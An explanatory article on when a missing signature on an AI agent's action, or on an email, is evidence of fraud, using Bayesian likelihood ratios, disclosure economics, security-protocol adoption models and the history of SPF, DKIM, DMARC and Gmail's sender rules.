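# When a missing signature on an AI agent's action is evidence of something wrong

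## What a missing signature can show

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or an organisation, such as requesting web pages, buying goods or calling other programs. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Several schemes now let an agent digitally sign its actions so that a website or a payment company can identify the operator. As long as signing is optional, websites receive both signed and unsigned actions and have to decide how to interpret the unsigned ones. Mail providers, browser makers and telephone companies have faced the same decision with older kinds of signature.

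An unsigned action is evidence of something wrong only if honest agents would usually have signed it. A website learns almost nothing from a missing signature if one honest agent in ten signs, but it can learn a great deal if 999 in 1,000 do. For rates in between, the website can use a short calculation to work out how much it learns and what it may reasonably do about it.

### An order for coffee

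Suppose a café owner tells an agent to order 20 kilograms of coffee beans from a wholesaler's website. The café is the operator. The wholesaler, who receives the order and checks whatever comes with it, is the verifier. The café's software has already generated a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically related numbers. The café keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign the order, the software runs its text (beans, price, delivery address, time) and the secret key through a function that produces a short string called the signature. The wholesaler runs the order, the signature and the public key through a second function, which returns yes or no. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes, and the signature for 20 kilograms fails if somebody changes the order to 200.

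A valid signature shows that whoever held the secret key signed exactly this order, but not who that was. To connect the key with the café, the wholesaler needs a credential, which is data that lets a party prove an identity or a permission, usually with a secret key. A bank might issue a certificate that links the café's name to its public key, or one that allows the holder to spend up to $500 a month. The wholesaler may also want an attestation, which is a signed statement about something. For example, the cloud company that hosts the agent could sign a statement of which software the agent runs. If the agent bypasses the web page and sends its request directly to the wholesaler's ordering program, with a signature that ties the request to a known key, the request is a signed tool call.

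### Valid, invalid, absent

A signature is valid if it passes the check, invalid if it arrives but fails, and absent if it never arrives. Invalid and absent signatures have different causes. A signature can be invalid because of forgery, an expired key, a wrong clock, or a server that rewrote part of the order in transit. An absent signature usually comes from an operator that never set up signing.

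A forger who lacks the café's key can attach an invalid signature or leave the signature out. If the wholesaler treats invalid signatures more harshly than absent ones, the forger will leave it out. So a verifier's policy on absent signatures limits how much protection it gets from its policy on invalid ones.

A missing signature leaves an order unidentified but doesn't show that it is harmful, since an honest baker may use an agent that has no signing feature. Signed orders can still do harm. A thief may sign with a stolen key or register his own key under a shell company. The café's own agent may misread its instructions, order 2,000 kilograms and sign the order correctly.

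The wholesaler may still have a good reason to turn away unidentified orders, even if it doesn't think they are fraudulent, because it has nobody to pursue if the payment fails. That reason holds however common signing is. But the claim that unsigned orders are more likely to be fraudulent needs data on how often signed and unsigned orders turn out to be fraudulent.

### The likelihood ratio

The calculation has three inputs. The signing share, s, is the fraction of honest actions of a given kind that arrive signed. The harmful signing share, h, is the same fraction for harmful actions. The base rate is the fraction of all actions of that kind, signed or not, that are harmful. In the wholesaler's case, the actions are orders from agents, and a harmful order might be one that uses a stolen card.

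At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 of every 100,000 such orders are harmful and 99,000 are honest. If no thief signs (h = 0) and 90% of honest agents do, the wholesaler receives 1,000 unsigned harmful orders and 9,900 unsigned honest ones. The probability that an unsigned order is harmful is 1,000 out of 10,900, or about 9%.

Bayes' rule, the general rule for revising a probability on new evidence, puts the same sum into a more portable form. It works with odds, here the number of harmful orders per honest one, which at a base rate of 1% is 1/99:

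odds of harm given no signature = odds of harm beforehand × (1 − h)/(1 − s)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a signature is to be missing when the sender is harmful than when the sender is honest. If s is 90% and h is zero, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10. The odds that the sender is harmful then rise from 1/99 to 10/99, which is the same 9% probability.

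| Signing share s | Likelihood ratio (h = 0) | Honest unsigned orders | Harmful unsigned orders | Probability that an unsigned order is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 89,100 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 9.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |

The probability that an unsigned order is bad rises mostly after the large majority of honest agents have started signing. As the share of honest agents who sign goes from zero to half, the probability only doubles, from 1% to 2%. As that share goes from 90% to 99%, the probability climbs from about 9% to about 50%, because nine tenths of the honest orders that were still unsigned are now signed. So even when most agents sign, 98% of unsigned orders could still be good.

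If thieves sign half of their orders, the 90% row has only 500 harmful unsigned orders against the same 9,900 honest ones, and the probability falls from 9.2% to 4.8%. The likelihood ratio shrinks in proportion to 1 − h, so a moderate h weakens the signal only moderately. An h close to 1 greatly weakens it even under near-universal adoption. With s at 99.9% and h at 99%, the ratio is back down to 10.

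When h exceeds s, the ratio drops below 1 and a missing signature is evidence that the sender is honest. Suppose only 10% of honest agents sign, because most operators haven't set up signing yet, while half the thieves sign because they have noticed that signed orders go through faster. Then 0.56% of unsigned orders are harmful, about half the base rate, compared with 4.8% of signed ones. This can happen early in a voluntary scheme, when the people keenest to look trustworthy may well include some who are dishonest.

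The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called an observation neutral if it leaves every prior belief unchanged, and proved that this happens exactly when the observation is equally likely under every hypothesis. A missing signature is therefore neutral exactly when h = s. Otherwise, the direction of the update depends only on which of s and h is larger. Two wholesalers who agree on that must also agree on whether a missing signature raises or lowers their estimate of fraud, even if they disagree widely about how much fraud there is.

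In practice, the wholesaler can't observe either share directly because it doesn't know which unsigned orders were honest. But it can count the fraction of all orders that arrive unsigned. Since unsigned harmful orders can't outnumber all harmful orders, the probability that an unsigned order is harmful is at most the base rate of harm divided by the unsigned fraction. If 40% of orders arrive unsigned and 1% of all orders are fraudulent, then at most 2.5% of unsigned orders are fraudulent, even if every fraudulent order is unsigned.

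The choice of "kind of action" can matter even more than the adoption figure. The table covers agents' orders, so the wholesaler can use it only if it can distinguish them from orders people place by hand in a browser. If it cannot, those people count as honest senders who do not sign. If agents place 5% of all honest orders and sign every one, s is 5% and the likelihood ratio is 1.05. Similarly, for ordinary web requests, the share of *agents* that use Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing agents' requests to websites, is an upper limit on the share of honest *visitors* that do.

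### How much adoption a response needs

A probability of 9% may be far too low to refuse an order and quite high enough to ask a question. What the wholesaler should do depends on what its mistakes cost. Let W be the cost of wronging an honest sender and M the cost of missing a harmful one. If p is the probability of harm given no signature, responding costs (1 − p) × W on average and doing nothing costs p × M. Responding is the cheaper course when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed W/M. Write R for W/M, put in the expression for the odds from Bayes' rule, and solve for s:

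s > 1 − (1 − h) × (odds of harm)/R

The odds here are from before anyone checked for signatures, 1/99 in the running example. The dollar amounts in the table below are invented. The wholesaler loses $500 when it misses a fraud, and it loses time, sales or goodwill whenever a response affects an honest customer.

| Response to an unsigned order | Cost if the customer is honest | R | s needed if h = 0 | s needed if h = 50% |
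|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the buyer to confirm by text message | $10 | 1/50 | 49% | 75% |
| Hold the order for a manual check | $50 | 1/10 | 90% | 95% |
| Refuse the order | $500 | 1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| Close the buyer's account and report a fraud | $5,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The level of adoption at which a missing signature justifies a response therefore depends on the response. Once half of honest agents sign, the text message is worth sending, as long as hardly any thieves sign. Closing accounts on the same evidence would be unjustified, because 49 or 50 honest customers would suffer for every thief.

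These figures depend heavily on the base rate. If a tenth of all orders were fraudulent, refusing unsigned ones would need a signing share of only 89%. If one in a thousand were fraudulent, it would need 99.9%. For very low-cost responses, the right-hand side can be negative. This happens when R is smaller than the odds of harm among all orders (with h = 0), and it means the response would be worthwhile even if the wholesaler applied it to everybody. The signature is then useful mainly for letting some customers skip the check.

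M counts only the loss that the response prevents, and a text message will not stop every thief. If it stops half of them, it saves an average of $250 per thief instead of $500, so R doubles to 1/25 and the required adoption rises from 49% to 75%.

The values of s and h, treated as fixed so far, can change once the wholesaler starts holding unsigned orders, because both honest operators and thieves then have a reason to sign.

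### Why signing can spread by itself

Economists worked out the honest operators' part of this decades ago, for sellers who know more than buyers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may print the exact count on the box, print "at least" some number, or print nothing. He may not lie, and buyers can check the count afterwards for free. If an unlabeled box held three apples, the seller could have got a better price by printing "at least three". The same goes for every number above zero, so buyers conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller expects this, so he prints the true count.

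Grossman argued that buyers can force full disclosure even from a lone seller whom they will never meet again. Full disclosure would be less surprising with many competing sellers, because the good ones want to stand apart from the bad. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and may conceal but not misreport them. If buyers respond sensibly to whatever they hear, he ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase, because they treat any omission with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

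*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and who can choose whether to reveal them. If only students above 3.8 reveal theirs, those who don't have a mean of 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs too. Once they do, the mean of those still withholding drops to 2.45, and everyone above that reveals theirs. The mean then drops to 2.225, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to the bottom.

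The first table above shows the same spiral, with signing in place of speaking. Each honest operator that starts signing raises s, which makes the wholesaler warier of the remaining unsigned orders and gives the next operator a stronger reason to sign. But a seller with three apples cannot truthfully print six, while a thief can often get hold of a key, so the argument applies to signatures only to the extent that harmful operators cannot obtain the credential, or do not want it because it would lead back to them.

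Unravelling also requires disclosure to be free, but to sign actions, somebody has to generate, guard and replace keys, and perhaps pay for a certificate. Smith's slides cover this case with a model that goes back to Robert Verrecchia in 1983. A student now reveals a transcript only if their grade exceeds the silent students' average by more than the cost of revealing it. With grades spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, the spiral stops at 2.0 plus twice the cost. If revealing a transcript costs the equivalent of 0.2 grade points, everyone below 2.4 stays silent, and at a cost of a full point everyone does.

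An obstacle closer to the situation of AI agents comes from the accounting scholar Ronald Dye. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. By the unravelling argument, they should all disclose it. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. When a manager says nothing, investors cannot tell whether the manager has no information, in which case the firm is average, or has bad news. They therefore set a price between the two, which is more than a firm with bad news is worth, so managers with bad news stay quiet.

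In symbols, let p be the share of managers with nothing to disclose, µ the average value of all firms, and T the value below which informed managers keep silent. Let F be the fraction of informed managers below T, and m the average value of their firms. Then investors value a silent firm at

(pµ + (1 − p)Fm) / (p + (1 − p)F)

and T settles where it equals this price, since a manager exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way. Smith shows that there is always exactly one such T, that it lies below the overall average, and that it rises with p.

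In the grade example, suppose 10% of students have no transcript. Solving for T gives about 2.48, and 24% of the students who do have a transcript hide it. If only 1% have no transcript, T is about 2.18 and 9% of the others hide theirs, so for every student who really has no transcript, about nine hide one.

Honest operators that cannot sign are the counterpart of Dye's uninformed managers. Their software may lack the feature, a company server may strip signatures from outgoing requests, or there may be no issuer that gives credentials to hobbyists. The wholesaler cannot verify the claim "I have no key". Milgrom noted that his own result assumes the buyer can check a claim such as "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case of uncheckable ignorance for others. These operators are the 1 − s term in the likelihood ratio. If 1% of honest agents cannot sign, the ratio can never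 exceed 100, however strong everyone else's incentive to sign is. Smith mentions another reading of the model, in which some managers do not care about the share price. Likewise, many operators may not care what a wholesaler thinks of them as long as the beans arrive.

Receivers may draw the wrong conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence when they lacked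 repeated feedback.

The silent senders were not making a mistake. In the grades example, if observers credit a silent student with 2.5 when they should assume the worst, every student below 2.5 does best to stay quiet. The silent students really average 2.25, so the observers overrate them by a quarter of a point, and will keep doing so until somebody shows them the true grades. A wholesaler finds out about this kind of error when card companies reverse fraudulent payments some weeks later, but somebody who glances at a warning on a screen and clicks past it usually gets no such feedback.

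Every sender in the game had something to disclose, so the result does not mean that verifiers should be more suspicious of missing signatures in general. At a signing share of 10%, a wholesaler who treated every unsigned order with extreme scepticism would make a far bigger error than one who ignored signatures altogether.

### The first adopters

Unravelling starts when someone gains by disclosing while everyone else is silent, and with security technology there is often no such person. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this problem. Each user faces a fixed cost to adopt and receives a benefit that grows with the fraction of others who have adopted. Users can wait, so each one adopts only when the benefit at that moment exceeds the cost. If the first few would lose by adopting, nobody adopts, even where everyone would be better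 off if they all adopted together.

The tipping point depends on how quickly the benefit grows. One common assumption, Metcalfe's law, makes a user's benefit proportional to the number of other users. Ozment and Schechter preferred a logarithmic curve, due to Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, on which early partners add more than later ones. With a maximum benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 in the model's units, adoption sustains itself only after someone has brought it to about 33% of users under Metcalfe's law, or about 9% on the logarithmic curve.

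Protocols that prove who sent a message face an extra obstacle to adoption, which Ozment and Schechter explained with two email users. Bob has adopted signing and receives an unsigned message that claims to come from Alice. Alice expects him to discard it if she signs all her mail, and to read it if she doesn't sign. Bob doesn't know whether she signs, and a genuine unsigned message looks the same as a forged one. He can accept all unsigned mail and lose the main benefit of signatures, or reject all of it and lose contact with everyone who has not adopted signing. In their model, he starts rejecting unsigned mail only once the benefit outweighs the loss of those correspondents, which is greatest when adoption is lowest.

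The response threshold explains why the spiral may never start. If a manual check is the wholesaler's gentlest response, nothing happens to unsigned orders until 90% of honest agents sign, so operators have little reason to sign before then. Gentler responses, such as the text message, are fairer and can begin when about half of honest agents sign, which can give operators a reason to sign sooner.

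Ozment and Schechter described six ways to get a protocol past the early stage of adoption: compel everyone to use it, compel enough users to reach the tipping point, bundle it with something people already want, design it to be useful within a single organisation, coordinate a group that adopts together, or subsidise the cost. Their case studies suggest that how a protocol gains its first users affects how widely it spreads afterwards. HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and proves a website's identity, got its start partly by compulsion, when Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it. Merchants and banks complied, but adoption spread little further. By their 2006 figures, fewer than 300,000 certificates existed, against 40 million registered names in .com alone.

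SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer securely, did not need outside compulsion to spread. It worked almost exactly like the commands it replaced, and an organisation that switched over its own machines got the full benefit at once. Fax machines had spread the same way, when companies bought them to connect their own offices. Companies also adopted IPsec, a general standard for securing Internet traffic, to give their staff a private connection to the office. But that use does not benefit anyone outside the company, and Ozment and Schechter found that it had done nothing to spur adoption elsewhere. A firm that requires signatures on its agents' calls to its own internal tools is in much the same position. It can reach a signing share near 100% among its own agents without changing the share that a coffee wholesaler sees.

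SSH also avoided Bob's problem. The client program keeps a record of which servers have proved their identity and checks that they do so again. If a server stops doing so, that is a downgrade, an unsigned action from a sender whose earlier actions were signed. The relevant s is then that sender's own record, not the average for all senders. The method works if no attacker interferes with the first connection, and it suits people who keep returning to the same few machines. Web browsers had no such history to rely on, because they constantly visit sites their users have never dealt with.

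For strangers, Ozment and Schechter proposed a public declaration. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign its entries. Alice's organisation could publish a signed entry stating that it authenticates all its messages. If Bob looks up that entry and finds it, he can safely reject unsigned mail in Alice's name; otherwise, he reads the mail as before. An attacker might try to delete the entry on its way to Bob, but DNSSEC requires each participating zone to keep a signed list of its entries, so Bob can tell that one is missing.

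A missing signature is much stronger evidence of forgery when the named sender is a declared signer, meaning one that has publicly stated that all its genuine messages are signed. Suppose that 10% of all honest senders sign, and that 1% of the messages in Alice's name are unsigned forgeries. If Bob knows only the general figure, an unsigned message from "Alice" has a 1.1% chance of being forged. If Alice has declared that she signs everything and fails to sign one genuine message in a thousand, the chance is 91%. Her declaration has this effect even if nobody else adopts signing.

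But DNSSEC had its own start-up problem. Hoffman's *Realities in DNSSEC Deployment* reported that more than eight years after the DNS root, the top of the directory, was first signed, both DNSSEC adoption and the protocols meant to build on it had languished. Work to make DNSSEC easier to adopt continues. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) studied a newer standard for setting up DNSSEC on a domain in an authenticated way, and found only three DNS operators that had implemented it. Among those three, 99.9% of the zones conformed to the standard, so the engineering seems sound. That fits the IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures*, which attributes such failures less to technology than to economics, poor usability and a misunderstanding of the risks and of what users need.

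A declaration also helps only with orders placed under the name of whoever made it. If an unsigned order uses the café's name, the wholesaler can look up whether the café has promised to sign. If a thief orders under a name nobody has heard of, there is no promise to look up, and the wholesaler can judge the missing signature only by how many agents sign in general.

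## Email: from optional authentication to refused mail

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, does not check the sender's address. Anyone who runs a mail server can put someone else's address on a message. Over the past two decades the industry has added three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which domain owners could adopt or ignore. Mail providers therefore had to decide how to treat mail that failed the checks or came from domains that had never set them up. Gmail at first often delivered such mail without a warning, later put a question mark beside it, and now refuses much of it.

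### What each check does

Suppose the café sends its orders from orders@cafe.example. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the café publishes a list in the DNS of the network addresses that may send its mail. When a server offers a message to the wholesaler's mail provider, the provider looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the server is on it. The list ends with an instruction to reject mail from any other server ("fail"), accept it with suspicion ("soft fail"), or draw no conclusion about it ("neutral").

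Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the café's server signs the message and puts the signature in its header, along with the café's domain and a label called a selector. The provider uses the domain and selector to find the public key in the DNS, then checks the signature.

SPF and DKIM can each pass for a domain other than the one in the "From" line that people see. SPF checks a separate return address, so a forger can put his own domain there, pass the check, and still show the wholesaler orders@cafe.example. If a message has no DKIM signature, the provider cannot easily look up whether the café normally signs, because the selector it needs would have been in the signature. Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, could not survey DKIM across the web for that reason.

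DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) deals with both problems. The provider requires SPF or DKIM to pass for the domain in the "From" line, a condition known as alignment. If neither does, the provider looks up the café's published policy, which can be "none", "quarantine" (treat the message with caution) or "reject". Providers can also send the café reports about mail sent in its name, which help it find any legitimate server it forgot to list.

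A café that publishes a "reject" policy becomes a declared signer, so unauthenticated mail in its name is suspect regardless of what other domains do. An SPF pass provides the same kind of evidence as a signature, although SPF doesn't use one. In this section, s is therefore the share of honest mail that passes at least one authentication check, and h is the share of harmful mail that does.

Hu and Wang tested how much a domain's declaration helps against forged mail. In December 2017 and January 2018 they sent 52,500 forged messages, in the names of 30 popular domains, to their own accounts at 35 mail services. At Gmail, 93% of the forgeries reached the inbox when the domain had no records, 66% when it had SPF or DKIM with a policy of "none", and 0% when its policy was "reject". Across all 35 services the figures were 60.5%, 47.3% and 28.4%. Only 16 of the services checked DMARC, and some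 of those did not always follow a "reject" policy.

Hotmail kept all of these forgeries out of the inbox, including those that claimed to come from domains with no records. But Hu and Wang sent only forged mail, so their test didn't measure how much legitimate mail Hotmail also kept out.

### Spammers publish records too

In 2004, when SPF was new, the security company CipherTrust examined about two million messages sent to its customers. LinuxSecurity (2004) reported that only about 5% came from domains with a valid record for SPF or Sender ID, a related standard that Microsoft backed. Slightly more of those messages were spam than legitimate mail. *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), CipherTrust's own announcement, reported 134 spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones among those that passed the check.

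*Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts* (Callaghan, 2004) reported that MX Logic, another security company, found that 10% of spam came from domains with SPF records. iTnews' *Spammers using new email authentication protocol* reported that MX Logic found a rate of 16% in a sample of more than 400,000 spam messages from about the same time.

Spammers could adopt sender authentication for very little money. In TechNewsWorld's *Survey Finds Spammers Embracing Sender Authentication*, Scott Chasin of MX Logic said that anybody could buy a throwaway domain for $5 and publish an SPF record for it. Steve Linford of Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, added that a spammer could list every Internet address as his own. Chasin also suggested, in a statement MSPAlliance carried, that some spammers published records to avoid a notice Hotmail planned to show on mail without one. A warning about missing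 records gives spammers a reason to create them, which raises h.

In 2004 a missing SPF record was almost no evidence of spam, because so few domains had published one, and the exact share of spam in all mail hardly matters to that result. CipherTrust found that 134 spam messages passed for every 100 honest ones, but those are counts, and a likelihood ratio compares rates. If spam made up more than 57% of all mail, an honest message was still more likely to pass than a spam message. Assuming that every message from a domain with a record passed, in CipherTrust's proportions, the likelihood ratio for a missing record was about 0.98 if half of all mail was spam and about 1.05 if three quarters was.

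These spammers' messages really did come from the $5 domains they named, so SPF worked as its designers intended. Spammers can raise h as high as they like for spam in general, but it stays near zero for forgeries of one protected domain, because the forger cannot use that domain's servers or its key. The security companies concluded that authentication needed a second step, in which providers keep a record of how each authenticated domain behaves. Callaghan called this "reputation analysis", and it became important again twenty years later.

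By 2011 the signal had improved. Mori, Takahashi and colleagues (2011), in *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, compared a month of mail to a company network, almost four million messages, with the senders' SPF records. A commercial filter had already sorted the messages into spam and honest mail by their content. Their counts give a likelihood ratio for each SPF result:

| SPF result | Share of spam | Share of honest mail | Likelihood ratio |
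|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 11.1% | 45.8% | 0.24 |
| No record | 75.1% | 45.4% | 1.7 |
| Neutral | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.4 |
| Soft fail | 6.9% | 6.7% | 1.04 |
| Fail | 5.4% | 1.0% | 5.2 |

About 40% of the mail was spam. Among messages from domains with no record, 52% were spam, so a missing record was weak evidence. A soft fail was almost no evidence of spam. A hard fail, from a domain that had asked receivers to reject such mail, was much stronger evidence, but 22% of those messages were not spam. The network turned away many connections from hijacked computers before the mail was counted, so the figures for all mail sent to it may have been different.

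Some domains in effect declare that they never send mail by publishing an SPF record that permits no server to send it. Mori and colleagues found 10,110 spam messages and 327 legitimate ones from such domains, so 97% of that mail was spam. They suspected that many of these records were mistakes by a few hosting companies, and some of the domains may have belonged to spammers.

### What 91% and 97% were worth

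Gmail's figures are much higher. Softpedia reported in December 2013 that 91.4% of the non-spam mail sent to Gmail users came from authenticated senders. DKIM covered 76.9% of that mail, SPF covered 89.1%, and 74.7% had both. An update to Google's *Internet-wide efforts to fight email phishing are working* (2013) put the overall figure at 97.4% in February 2016.

If no spam were authenticated, the likelihood ratio for unauthenticated mail would have been 1/0.086, or about 12, in 2013, and 1/0.026, or about 38, in 2016. These are upper limits, because spammers do authenticate some of their mail. Google's post doesn't give the share of spam that was authenticated, so the table uses several assumed rates. One of them, 11%, is the SPF pass rate that Mori and colleagues found for spam on their company network.

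| Share of spam that is authenticated (h) | Likelihood ratio, 2013 | Likelihood ratio, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 38 |
| 11% | 10 | 34 |
| 50% | 6 | 19 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 4 |

A few very large senders dominate even the 2016 average, and counting domains instead of messages gives a different result. In January 2018, Hu and Wang found a valid SPF record on 44.9% of the million most popular domains, and some kind of SPF record on about 73% of the top thousand. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains.

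The right value of s for a message therefore depends on the kind of sender it claims to come from. When mail that claims to come from a bank arrives unauthenticated, something is probably wrong. About half of domains have records. If about the same share of small organisations' honest mail is authenticated, the likelihood ratio for an unauthenticated message from an unfamiliar small charity is at most about 2.

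### The question mark

Gmail's first visible response to unauthenticated mail was a mild warning. In February 2016, its website began showing a question mark in place of the sender's photo when it could not authenticate a message. In *Making email safer for you*, Rae-Grant (2016) noted that "not all affected email will necessarily be dangerous" and asked users to be careful with links and replies. That August, Google's *Making email safer with new security warnings in Gmail* (2016) announced the mark for Android phones as well.

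Marking unauthenticated mail with a question mark, rather than refusing it, was sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the messages that get past Gmail's filters is harmful. Of 100,000 delivered messages, 100 are then harmful. If 2.6% of honest mail is unauthenticated, about 2,600 honest messages carry the question mark. Even if every harmful message carries it too, fewer than 4% of the marked messages are harmful. Refusing all marked mail would block about 2,600 honest messages to stop at most 100 harmful ones, while an icon does little harm to honest senders.

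An icon is useful only if people act on it, so Hu and Wang tested whether they do. They recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for what looked like a survey about email habits. They could add their own warning because Yahoo didn't show any. Ten days after the survey, participants whose mail settings allowed tracking received a message that appeared to come from Mechanical Turk's technical support and asked them to click a link. For half the participants, the message included a written warning that the sender was unverified. The link led to a harmless page that recorded the click.

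Of the 94 people who opened the message without a warning, 46 clicked (48.9%), compared with 32 of the 86 who opened it with the warning (37.2%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from a 3-point increase in clicking to a 26-point decrease. The warning was a sentence in the body of the message, which is harder to overlook than Gmail's icon. Gmail explained its icon only when the user moved the mouse over it.

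If the warning prevents about a quarter of the clicks, as the raw figures suggest, R is four times as high as it would be if everybody obeyed it.

Hu and Wang found that only nine of the 35 services showed a warning, and only four showed one in their mobile apps. Some services made forgeries more convincing. When a forged message used the address of one of the recipient's contacts, 25 services displayed the contact's real photo, details or past messages beside it. The Czech service Seznam.cz put a green tick and the words "trusted address" on a forged sender.

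### From a warning to a refusal

Gmail was stricter with mail that arrived over IPv6, the newer system of Internet addresses. By 2013, such mail might go to spam unless the sending server had a matching pair of DNS entries and the domain passed SPF or DKIM. RIPE Labs noted that the email community had been considering mandatory authentication for all mail over IPv6. Receivers can set stricter requirements on a new channel because doing so cuts off fewer old systems. In 2022 John Levine, who later co-edited the revised DMARC standard, wrote in a network operators' thread, *Gmail (thus Nanog) rejecting ipv6 email*, that Gmail would not accept unauthenticated mail over IPv6.

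In November 2022, according to Trend Micro, Gmail began requiring SPF or DKIM from every sender. Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%.

Gmail and Yahoo tightened their rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* define these as anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A bulk sender needs SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and the domain in its "From" line must align with the SPF or DKIM domain. It must also keep its spam-report rate below 0.3% and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM, but the 0.3% limit applies to them too.

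Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Gmail adds up mail from all subdomains, and that a sender that reaches about 5,000 messages in a single day remains a bulk sender permanently. Mail to company accounts on Google Workspace is exempt. Yahoo avoided setting a fixed number. Mailgun, an email delivery company, reported that Yahoo representative Marcel Becker said any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender.

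Google enforced its requirements gradually. Gmail first returned temporary errors on some of the failing mail, with a code that showed which check had failed, then began to reject a growing share. In November 2025, Google stepped up enforcement, with both temporary and permanent rejections. The requirements did not change, according to DMARCguard, but more senders saw permanent errors instead of temporary ones. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025 for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses, such as outlook.com and hotmail.com.

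Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's results for 2024. Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good practice. AutoSPF, which like Valimail sells email authentication services, describes both the 65% and the 265 billion as changes from 2023. If that is right, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived in 2024, nearly 400 million a day.

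These totals do not separate honest newsletters that set up DKIM, which raise s, from spammers that did the same, which raise h. Other senders may have given up. Google's figures show that the rules changed senders' behavior, but not how much more likely an unauthenticated message now is to be harmful.

### Why refusal took so long

The first general requirement came nine years after the 91.4% figure, and rejections increased three years after that, in 2025. Much of the delay came from the risk of losing legitimate mail. Refusing all unauthenticated mail would have blocked one legitimate message in 12 in 2013 and one in 38 in 2016. Hu and Wang called such losses "unacceptable" for a mail service because they drive users away.

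Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, and a user would accept 100 extra spam messages to avoid losing one real one. The formula for the response threshold then supports refusing unauthenticated mail only if s is above 99% when no spam is authenticated, or above 99.5% when half of it is. Gmail's 97.4% was too low in either case.

Gmail's filters already stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Kumaran. If they do equally well on unauthenticated mail, refusing 1,000 unauthenticated spam messages keeps only about one more out of the inbox. That gain is so small that even an s of 99.9% might not justify refusing unauthenticated mail on the ground that it is probably spam.

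The bulk rules make more sense as a demand that senders identify themselves. Gmail can enforce a 0.3% limit on spam reports only if it can trace each message to a responsible domain. Kumaran complained that careless bulk senders let attackers "easily hide in their midst". The rules amount to the reputation system that security companies called for in 2004.

The rules also reduced the burden on honest senders. A business that mails 5,000 people a day can usually afford to set up DKIM, or already pays a company that does it. When Gmail returns a temporary error, the sender learns what to fix and its server can try again, whereas mail in a spam folder may go unnoticed for weeks. Because Gmail and Yahoo acted together, senders could hardly avoid the rules by ignoring one provider. Ozment and Schechter had listed compulsion as one way to spread a protocol, and here two companies whose users most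 bulk senders need to reach applied it.

### Forwarded mail and small senders

Some honest mail fails even though its sender did everything right. If the wholesaler automatically forwards mail from an old address to a new one, the café's order reaches the new provider from the old provider's server, which isn't on the café's SPF list. A DKIM signature survives forwarding if nobody alters the message, but mailing lists often add a footer or change the subject line, which invalidates the signature. Mori and colleagues found that 14% of honest messages from domains with valid SPF records ended in a fail or soft fail in the company network they studied. They attributed these failures mainly to forwarding and to people who send mail from an address at one provider through another provider's server.

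DMARC made this worse for mailing lists, because a domain owner who sets a "reject" policy asks receivers to refuse mail that a list has altered. After Yahoo adopted that policy for its users' addresses in 2014, their messages to lists began to bounce. Gmail's bulk rules therefore exempt forwarded and mailing-list mail from alignment. A newer protocol, ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), lets each server along the way pass on its authentication results. In 2022, Levine thought ARC was slowly undoing the damage to lists, but another participant in the same discussion said it did not work as advertised.

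Domain owners also make mistakes in their SPF records. *SPF Beyond the Standard*, by Ashiq, Li and colleagues, found syntax errors in only 0.4% of cases, but problems when a receiver evaluated the record in 7.7%. Either kind of problem could disrupt legitimate mail.

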